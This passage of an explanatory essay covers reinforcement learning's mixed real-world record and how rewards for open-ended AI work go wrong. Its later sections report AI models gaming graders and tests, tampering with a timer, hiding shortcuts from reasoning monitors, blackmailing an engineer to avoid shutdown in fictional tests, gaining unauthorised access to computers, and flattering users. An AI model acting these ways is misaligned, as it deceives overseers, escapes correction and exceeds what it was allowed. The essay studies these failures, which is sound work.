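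Igor Markov, another chip design specialist, published a broader critique, saying the paper had missing data and too few comparisons on public test cases. In September 2023 *Nature* added a note warning readers that the paper's claims were in question, and Kahng retracted his commentary.

Google's team answered that the San Diego group had not run Google's method as described. The group had skipped the training on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many machines to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, and stopped before the policy had finished learning. Its test designs also used older manufacturing technology. Google's team pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells rival software. On the skipped training, the critics reasonably replied that Google's chips were secret, so outsiders could not train on them, and that, according to the notes accompanying Google's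 code, training from scratch had worked about as well on one public design.

*Nature* investigated and let the paper stand. In September 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum in which the team gave more detail on the method, stressed how much the earlier training matters, and announced that outsiders could now download a policy already trained on 20 blocks from Google's chips. The journal's decision does not answer the critics' main question, which was whether reinforcement learning beats annealing given the same time and computing power.

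Google also reported that AlphaChip had laid out 10 blocks of one AI chip, 15 of the next and 25 of the one after that, and that MediaTek had adapted it for its own products. This is real deployment, and a company that spends billions on these chips has good reason not to use poor layouts. Both sides may well be right about what they tested. A policy trained on many Google blocks could be very useful for the next Google block, which resembles them, and still have no advantage on an unfamiliar public design.

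The imperfect reward did less harm here than it might have, because engineers could run every promising layout through the full design software before manufacturing it. They could discard a layout with short wires but bad timing after a day, while a drug developer may need years to discover an equivalent flaw. But the improvement Google published for its latest chip is in wire length, which was about 6% shorter than in human layouts. The company has not released the speed and power figures that would let outsiders judge how much this improved the finished chip.

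## Other explanations for the pattern

Games have a clear reward, an exact simulator and a cheap way to evaluate every attempt, and applications that lacked these seem to have done worse. The table below tests this claim on eighteen of the main cases. For systems that did not learn from a reward, such as AlphaFold, the first column refers to the number their developers tried to improve. "Cheap evaluation" means people could find out quickly and at little cost whether the system served its real purpose.

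| Application | Clear reward | Faithful simulator | Cheap evaluation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video compression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| AlphaDev's sorting routines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Alibaba's stock orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Loon's balloon controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deployment, until the company closed |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Demonstration |
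| Google's data-centre cooling | Yes | No | Yes | Deployment |
| AlphaFold's protein structures | Yes | No | Yes | Deployment |
| YouTube recommendations | Partly | No | Yes | Deployment |
| Walking robots | Partly | Partly | Yes | Deployment |
| AlphaChip's layouts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Deployment, benefit disputed |
| Commercial cooling | Partly | No | Partly | Successful field trial |
| Tokamak control | Yes | Partly | Partly | Repeated demonstration |
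| OpenAI's robot hand | Yes | Partly | Partly | Demonstration, then dropped |
| Driving learned by self-play | No | Partly | No | Demonstration |
| GNoME's crystals | Partly | Partly | No | Demonstration |
| AI Clinician | Yes | No | No | Stalled |
| Poker methods in business | No | No | Unknown | Stalled, as far as anyone has published |
| Watson for Oncology | No | No | No | Deployment, since ended |

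Ease of evaluation matches the outcomes best. Eight of the nine applications with a "yes" in that column reached deployment, compared with two of the other nine. Having a faithful simulator seems to have mattered less, since only four of those eight had one.

Some cases don't fit the pattern well. Loon had everything in its favour and still ended. The cooling controllers worked without a simulator. AlphaProof met all three conditions but never went into routine use, and a general language model did better at the Olympiad a year later. Watson for Oncology met none of the conditions but still reached hospitals, which shows that customers can buy a product before anyone knows whether it works.

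### How far to trust the table

Eighteen cases is a small sample, and it isn't random. Companies announce projects they expect to look good, and projects that fail early usually leave no public trace. Hassabis has said that he looks for problems with a clear objective and either data or a simulator, so DeepMind's successes were bound to have these features. Measuring how much the features matter would require DeepMind's results on problems without them, but it mostly avoided those problems.

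Public lists of successes are incomplete too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) could find only two real products that used reinforcement learning with neural networks, both at Google: data-centre cooling and a service that designs image-recognition networks. Irpan, who worked at Google, had expected to find recommendation systems too, but believed that other methods still dominated that field. The following year, Google researchers described a YouTube recommender trained with reinforcement learning.

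Hindsight is also a problem, because a reward is easier to call clear once the system has worked. Video compression is marked "yes" in the table, although its reward, PSNR, only approximates what viewers see. GNoME is marked "partly", although its distance from the convex hull is just as precise a number. Someone who filled in the first column without knowing the outcomes might well have given both the same mark. Hindsight affects the evaluation column somewhat less, because test times and costs are documented.

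### Algorithms that needed too much data

Irpan thought the algorithms caused much of the trouble. Rainbow, a DeepMind program for Atari games, needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match the median human score on games that most people pick up in a few minutes. Training was also unreliable. When Irpan trained a program to balance a simulated pendulum, three out of ten runs failed, although all ten differed only in their random starting point.

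These methods did need many attempts to learn, but that problem is hard to separate from the lack of a simulator. The total time and money needed is the number of attempts multiplied by the time and money each one takes, and a simulator makes each attempt fast and almost free. AlphaZero could therefore learn chess even though it needed a very large number of games.

Rainbow acts once every four frames, so its 18 million frames contain 4.5 million decisions. At about 300 data points a day, a cooling plant in the Trane trials would take 41 years to supply as many. Algorithms have since improved a great deal. *EfficientZero*, an essay on a later program of that name, reports that the program reached 116% of median human performance on a set of 26 Atari games after 100,000 decisions in each, or about two hours of play. A cooling plant would take eleven months to supply 100,000 data points. The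 comparison is crude because running a chiller differs from playing an Atari game, but it suggests that even a 45-fold improvement would not have met the managers' deadline of a few weeks.

### Systems that change and hide things

In 2019 Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and colleagues at Google and DeepMind listed nine challenges for reinforcement learning in the real world. Some, such as rewards that nobody has fully specified and limited samples from the real system, arise because the real world lacks conditions that games provide. Others are separate difficulties, including delays, safety limits, operators who want explanations, and systems that change or that a program can only partly observe.

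Hidden information alone cannot explain the pattern, because the methods worked in poker and Dota, which also involve hidden information. But a poker simulator deals the hidden cards, so a program can practise against every possible hand as often as it would come up in a real game. No simulator can likewise generate what a doctor noticed about a patient but never wrote down.

Change does not always cause failure either. Behdin and colleagues distinguish four sources of change: the program's own actions alter its surroundings, outside conditions change, people revise their goals, and situations arise that training never covered. But two of their main examples are successes. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a matching system that keeps learning from the results of its matches, and it brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers,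 handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions they accept. Its developers can release a new policy and collect data on it within about two hours. One update made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Both systems still receive a reward after deployment, so their developers can see when performance drops and correct it. Changing conditions are much more harmful when results arrive months later or never, so this explanation also depends on how easily performance can be evaluated.

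### Incumbents that were already good

Irpan also offered a rule of thumb that, except in rare cases, an algorithm built for a particular problem works faster and better than reinforcement learning. An off-the-shelf tree search that could look ahead using the game's own software easily outscored DeepMind's early Atari program. Boston Dynamics' robots, which many people assumed had learned to walk by trial and error, relied on classical control, although Spot's later software added reinforcement learning.

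A new method has less to gain when the existing one is already good, which helps to explain MuZero's modest saving on YouTube and the argument over AlphaChip. But a small gain can still be worthwhile if the company can detect it. The sample needed to detect an improvement grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement's size, so detecting half the improvement takes about four times the sample. Meta could confirm its tiny gain because it had billions of advertising impressions. A sepsis trial would need about 49,000 patients to detect a fall in the death rate from 20% to 19%, roughly four times as many as it would need to detect a fall to 18%. Good existing methods are therefore a much bigger obstacle in hospitals than in advertising.

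### Business decisions and publicity

Some systems, such as Streams and Loon, worked but were shut down for other reasons. Streams' alerts involved no learning, so the lack of a reward or simulator cannot explain why Google shut it down. Connecting to hospital records was an obstacle for both Streams and the Watson adviser at MD Anderson.

The effects of regulation are harder to separate from those of evaluation. Drug regulators mainly require trials in patients, which developers would need anyway to find out whether a drug works. Business decisions explain fairly well why some deployed systems were discontinued, but they don't explain as well why other work, such as GNoME's crystals, never got beyond a demonstration.

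The announcements were also publicity, and probably nobody seriously attempted some of the uses they named, especially the more exotic ones for Libratus. If so, counting those uses as failures would make the methods look worse than they were. Publicity can explain why companies announced so many applications, but not why only some lasted, since DeepMind publicised AlphaFold and GNoME with similar enthusiasm.

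### Programs that started from nothing

A more serious rival explanation is that the early programs failed because they knew nothing about the world before training began. Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, made this case in *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (The Gradient, 2018). He imagined someone who has never played any game and learns which moves are legal in a new one, but not what they mean or how the scoring works. This person barely manages to win after thousands of losses. People normally learn a game by asking about the rules, remembering similar games and taking advice. Kurenkov blamed learning from scratch for much of the programs' need for large amounts of data and for their inability to do more than one thing.

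Irpan agreed that good prior knowledge could greatly shorten learning, but expected that designing it would be very hard. Language models later acquired this knowledge by learning to predict text, so nobody had to design it.

Shunyu Yao, a researcher at OpenAI, set out the fullest version of the argument in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors (what the program knows beforehand). Researchers had spent decades on algorithms before OpenAI turned to environments. It built Gym, a standard collection of games and control tasks, and then World of Bits and Universe, which tried to turn websites and other software into games. Programs trained this way never came close to using a computer well, and what they learned in one environment did not carry over to another. Yao concludes that they lacked the necessary priors.

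This history is awkward for the original explanation. OpenAI had supplied environments to practise in and scores to maximise, and it still wasn't enough.

Prior knowledge helps reinforcement learning by making early successes more common. Suppose a task on a website takes ten correct choices in a row, with 20 options each time, and the program earns a reward only at the end. A program that chooses at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward and never learns. A program that already picks the right option half the time succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

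Pretraining on text was not enough on its own to make agents generalize to new games. In 2019 Yao used GPT-2, an early language model, to play text adventure games. It took millions of steps to improve at a single game and was no better at the next one. He thought people manage new games more easily partly because they can reason before they act. A player might reason that a dungeon is dangerous, so a weapon would help, and a locked chest is a good place to look for one.

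In classical theory, letting a program think in this way should make learning harder. If one of two boxes contains a million dollars, a random choice is worth $500,000 on average. If 998 empty boxes are added, it is worth $1,000. Thoughts resemble the empty boxes because there are endlessly many and none of them changes anything outside the program. Yao answers that pretraining covers so many similar situations that the model can identify which thoughts are likely to be useful. He admits he can't fully explain why this works so well.

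Unfamiliar games provide a fairly direct test. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes a paper by Julian Togelius and colleagues, who argued that programs trained on one game break down when it changes slightly and that language models play new games surprisingly badly. Much of the second claim is now out of date. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of games new to the player, and every leading model scored below 1% when it launched, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. The model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report similar progress on the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, where, in six months, the best models went from struggling to winning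 over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

### The Remote Labor Index

Those tests still have the advantages of games. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 240 projects, most of them work that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

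In October 2025, the best agent passed six of the projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The best evidence that prior knowledge matters comes from projects that give an AI model a brief in ordinary language. One asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another asks for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Nobody wrote a reward function for these tasks or built a simulator of the client. The AI model has to understand the brief, which no descendant of AlphaZero could have done.

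But the agents that scored 2.5% were also pretrained, so something else must account for much of the rise over the next 13 months. Nobody has separated the possible causes. Models became larger and learned from far more tasks with automatically checked answers. The set-up around them also improved. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents a full desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. It also added a second agent that inspects their work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. This provides an easily obtained but imperfect evaluation signal, which the Center found especially useful.

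Judging the finished work is still expensive. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The Center for AI Safety later built an automatic judge and adjusted it until its average matched human verdicts on older models. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones. It gave GPT-5.5, a newer model, a pass rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how this could happen. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

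Mazeika and colleagues also excluded from the index projects that need discussion with a client and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The 41.3% therefore applies to work that a person can assess in one sitting.

Models have done less well on other tests of real work. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two newest, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

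### What remains of the original explanation

Pretraining has reduced the need for a simulator most. A model that starts out roughly competent at a task needs far fewer attempts to learn it, so it can often do without a simulator that allows millions. Pretraining has also reduced the need for a hand-written reward, at least where plain-language instructions are enough. It has reduced the need for evaluation much less, because developers still have to find out whether the work was good, and they can't learn that from the model's prior knowledge.

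Yao himself reaches a similar view. He points out that AI has beaten champions and passed difficult exams without changing the economy much, and he blames the way researchers evaluate it. Tests usually run automatically, while people at work ask questions along the way. Tests also usually treat each task as separate, while a programmer gets better at a company's code as she solves more problems in it.

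Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gives prior knowledge much less credit. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any program or simulator, so a program has to keep learning from its own experience. If they are right, what a model learned from text will often be incomplete or out of date, and the model will need a steady supply of real results to correct it. Evaluation would then matter more than it did for AlphaZero, which could stop learning once it played well enough because the rules of chess stayed the same.

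Medicine may be the best field for comparing the explanations. Language models are trained on a great deal of medical knowledge, and MAI-DxO's lead over physicians suggests how much that helps when each case has a known diagnosis. In sepsis treatment, there is no known correct dose to check against. A language model might well give better advice than the AI Clinician did, but doctors would need a large trial to find out.

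## Setting objectives for open-ended work

Most of the work that people now give to language models has no score. A client knows whether she likes a floor plan, and a patient knows whether an explanation made sense, but neither supplies a number that a program could collect a million times. To train a model on such work, developers have to replace the score with something else, such as a hand-written measure, a prediction of what people would prefer, an automatic test, a list of criteria or a set of principles. Any of these can be slightly wrong, and training can magnify the error.

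### A boat race that never ended

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of reward hacking, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

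The game's designers put the targets along the course, so human players usually hit them as they race. But the boat never finished the race, so unlike in Dota, there was no result to check its points against. Anyone who looked only at its score would have thought it an excellent racer.

Language models have since done similar things with real software. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a piece of code. In one attempt, o3 found the correct answer the grading program had already computed, returned it as its own and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and it answered no every time. So the model could identify this as cheating, but its training had not made it act on that knowledge.

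*Why do models task game*, a 2026 study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, uses tasks such as getting a dashboard to draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds, as measured by a script. It raises the possibility that models which game such tasks are also more likely to bluff about software that doesn't exist, though a developer's priorities could explain both behaviours. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* describes a security test in which two OpenAI models tried to get the stored answers instead of solving the problems. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this to poor operational security and two faults in the models, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

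A model that learns small hacks can also become more likely to attempt larger ones. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model on examples of hacking that did little harm raised its rate of successful hacking on tasks where this caused serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made the habit spread more easily. But researchers at Anthropic had found something similar using real programming tasks from Claude's training. As their experimental model learned to cheat on these tasks, it behaved worse on all six of their tests of misalignment. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the spread, so what it learned seems to have depended partly on whether it understood the cheating to be allowed.

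### Why optimisation finds the flaws

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to a broader claim, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A search that optimizes the measure is enough to cause this, even if nobody is trying to game it.

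Suppose a model's answers vary in true quality from 0 to 10, spread evenly, and an automatic grader marks them exactly right. The exception is one answer in a thousand, which is worthless but has some feature that makes the grader give it 12. A developer generates a number of answers and keeps the one with the highest mark:

| Answers to choose from | Average mark of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
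|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

The grader is the same in every row and is right 99.9% of the time. It is very useful when there are ten answers to choose from, because a worthless one is seldom among them. Among 10,000 answers there is almost always a worthless one, and it always gets the highest mark. The highest mark keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who saw only the middle column would think the search was going well. Testing the grader on ordinary answers would not reveal the problem either, because the search ends up selecting unusual ones.

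Reinforcement learning is a much stronger search method than picking from a list, because each success makes similar attempts more likely. It can therefore reach answers the original model would almost never have produced.

Theorists proved a more general result in 2022. They called a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If the program can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it reaches each situation. If the proxy uses different weights from the true reward, some shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.

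The theorem does not establish how large the damage will be, or whether training will go in that direction. It also allows for useful proxies that cannot be hacked when the number of possible policies is limited. This fits the experience of Meta's bidding and Google's cooling, where engineers left the learner far fewer ways to go wrong than a model has when it writes reports and runs software.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

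Most people, like the managers of cooling plants, can recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. They find it easier, for instance, to choose the better of two essays than to give one a mark out of ten. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person compared pairs of short video clips about 900 times, which took less than an hour, and nobody had to define a backflip in terms of joints and angles.

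For language models the method works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in a request and an answer and outputs a single number, r.
3. The first model practises by reinforcement learning, with r as its reward.

The second step needs a formula that connects numbers to choices. The usual one is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

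P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have the same r, each wins half the time. With a lead of 1, the answer with the higher r wins about 73% of the time, and with a lead of 3, about 95%. Chess ratings use the same idea on a different scale. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log P for the choices people made. If the model gave the winning answer a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31, and if it gave 27%, the loss is 1.31.

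The formula puts every answer on one scale, as if all the raters wanted the same thing. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The best fit gives short answers a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that only maximises r will always answer briefly, so 40% of people will never get what they prefer. For Rawat, deciding whose preferences count is a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's wishes into one decision.

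The third step needs a restraint, because the reward model has mostly seen answers like those of the starting model and may be badly wrong about others. Developers therefore maximise

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where y is an answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. KL is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the new model gives, so it grows as the model drifts. The weight β sets how much drift costs. The best possible policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

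π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the starting model gives a decent answer, with r = 2, 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% of the time, it gives a bad answer that the reward model overrates at 6. With β = 2, the bad answer's share rises to 0.7%. With β = 1 it rises to 5%, and with β = 0.5 to 75%. The penalty works well at β = 2 and hardly at all at β = 0.5, and developers have to find a good value of β without knowing which answers the reward model overrates.

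The method was still a great success. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. But the reward model predicts approval, which can differ from quality, just as Watson's agreement with cancer specialists could not show that patients did better.

In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, people had limited time to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After training on human preferences, the model was hardly better at the tasks, but the judges accepted its wrong answers considerably more often. It had learned to argue more persuasively and to write faulty code that was harder to check.

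OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with a product. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they wrote. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* reports that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and that neither its offline evaluations nor its live comparisons had caught the problem. Live comparisons had worked well for YouTube and Meta, but they can only detect changes in what they measure, and many users like flattery.

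### How quality rises and then falls

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a model can optimise a learned reward before its answers get worse. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's output, optimised answers against the smaller models, and then scored the results with the large one.

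The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. With d as the square root of KL, a measure of how far the answers had moved from the starting model, the gold score followed two simple curves:

- for picking the best of n answers, d × (a − b × d)
- for reinforcement learning, d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depended on the reward model and differed between the two methods. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the first curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and returns to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. Larger reward models, and more comparisons to train them on, delayed the decline. The penalty for drifting did not produce a better gold score for a given amount of drift, so its effect was much like that of stopping the training earlier.

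The models behind these curves were small by today's standards, and a network stood in for the human. Later work has mostly confirmed the curves' shape and made a simple fix look less likely. Some newer methods learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, and researchers found in 2024 that their results also improve and then worsen. Other teams trained several reward models and used the lowest score, much as the Trane controller marked down actions on which its ten networks disagreed. This helps a good deal, but reward models trained on the same comparisons often make the same mistakes.

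Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that the drift penalty can fail even in theory if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a score of 1,000 to an answer that the starting model produces once in a million times. A new model that gives this answer 1% of the time gains about 10 points on average, but its KL is only about 0.08, which means it has hardly changed by that measure. The real reward models that Kwa's team examined mostly did not seem to make errors of this kind.

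### Automatic tests and hidden shortcuts

Tasks with automatically checkable answers avoid many of these problems, since a proof checker's result doesn't depend on how pleasing the answer is. Programming tasks with good tests come fairly close to that standard.

Outside mathematics, the test usually covers only part of the aim. Liu and colleagues point out that agents which use software tools tend to learn accuracy but ignore the time and cost of their work. They propose tests with several tools that do the same job, some of which are slow or have hidden fees. That would make the reward more complete, but someone has to think of including fees. A model with access to a computer can also sometimes change the test itself, as o3 did with its timer.

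Developers can often catch a model taking shortcuts by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, since models often describe their shortcuts there. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalized a model for these descriptions and found that it stopped mentioning the shortcuts but continued to take them.

Google did the same thing by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solutions with the marks of a hack became 26% more common during the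 run. The report also says that in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. Confessed hacks would have fallen from 89 to about 80, so a developer who counted only those would have believed that the penalty was working. This was a single small run, but together with the comparison run and OpenAI's earlier result, it makes a strong case for leaving the reasoning out of the reward, which is Google's policy.

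That policy preserves the reasoning as evidence only while models need to write their thoughts down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than an earlier model. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

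### Rubrics graded by a model

Much useful work can't be checked by a simple program, but an expert can still list what a good answer should contain. A language model can then check answers against this list, called a rubric. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health and more than 48,000 criteria written by 262 doctors. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

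A rubric for answering a message about chest pain might give 10 points for advising the person to call an ambulance and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtract 8 for inventing a drug dose. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but invents a dose earns 2 points out of 15. The rubric has the same difficulty as the rewards for driving, since somebody decided that the good advice outweighs the invented dose.

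OpenAI found that its model grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. Researchers at Scale AI then used rubrics as the reward in training, and their results on HealthBench were more than a quarter better than when a model gave one overall mark. Splitting a judgement into small questions seems to make each one easier to answer correctly.

Rubrics can fail because the list is incomplete, as the Remote Labor Index found with its checklists. If most criteria reward mentioning something, a model can also score higher by mentioning everything, and the reader then has to find the important sentence in a long answer.

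The grader can also be flawed. In 2025 a group that included researchers at Tencent found that one of their training runs had collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only an opening phrase, such as a promise to work step by step, which its grader marked correct. Several well-known models made the same mistake when used as graders, and some accepted even a lone punctuation mark surprisingly often. Training the grader on such empty answers largely fixed this fault, but it is harder to protect a grader against tricks that no model has yet found.

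### Teaching the reasons

A rubric covers one task, and developers can't write one for every situation an agent may meet. Anthropic has therefore tried to teach Claude general principles, set out in a document it calls a constitution. In the earliest version, from 2022, a model used written principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replaced many of the human choices used to train a reward model. More recent work includes the principles in the text the model reads.

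*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The team thinks the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, while the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. Without relevant safety training, the model seems to have fallen back on stories about AI in its training data.

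They first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations much like the tests, in which the assistant behaved well. They then varied the material:

| Training material | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
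| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly poor, given that every example showed the right behaviour in almost the same situation. Choosing the examples with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training worked even worse, apparently because that model was bad at evaluating such situations. Explanations made a much larger difference than examples of the behaviour alone.

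The last row is the most interesting because in those examples a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. With 1/28 of the material, these examples matched the best result from the near-copies of the test and did better on a broader audit of behaviour. Quality mattered a great deal. When the advice was prepared without having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19%.

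Training on near-copies of the test risks the problem described by Goodhart's law. It lowered the rate of misbehavior on the test without improving results on the separate audits, so it mostly made the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

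Training on documents also helped. In another experiment, a large set of texts about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training can end up with different values if they were first trained on documents about different principles. So the documents seem to affect how a model interprets the later examples.

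In December 2026 Lindsey was less hopeful, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This can be reconciled with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who had also found limits. The most direct kind of training barely generalised, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself. Their successes show that some training carries over to some new situations, but Lindsey's remark suggests that this is still not the usual result.

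Kutasov and colleagues also do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training tasks encouraged it. Teaching a model principles doesn't replace the reward in the rest of training, so a model that reads about honesty but is also rewarded for faking test results is being taught two conflicting things.

Other researchers have gone back to scoring the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, each with public benchmarks. An agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, looked at the scores and tried again. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents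 had not used. That is good evidence that the agents did more than exploit the scores. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that even the wider audits are proxies, and that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training. The approach also works only for faults that people already know how to measure.

### Rewards from experience

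David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton think the trouble comes from relying on human judgement at all. A person who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what already looks good to her, and would have to eat the cake to find out whether it is good. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. Turing Post summarises the proposal as basing rewards on consequences instead of raters' opinions.

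The two have long treated reward as central. In 2021 they claimed with two colleagues that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward, a claim quoted in Sutton's slides for the Deep RL Course. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the new essay with Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that general methods with a lot of computing power eventually beat human insight. Investors seem to find the idea plausible. *Era of Experience* (2026) recounts that Silver has left DeepMind to found a company based on it, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first round.

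Silver and Sutton's proposal is more flexible than a single fixed score. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, with a network choosing and weighting these measurements according to what the user wants. The system would later adjust the weights based on how satisfied the user was. Silver and Sutton argue that people could gradually fix a bad reward this way, before it did serious damage.

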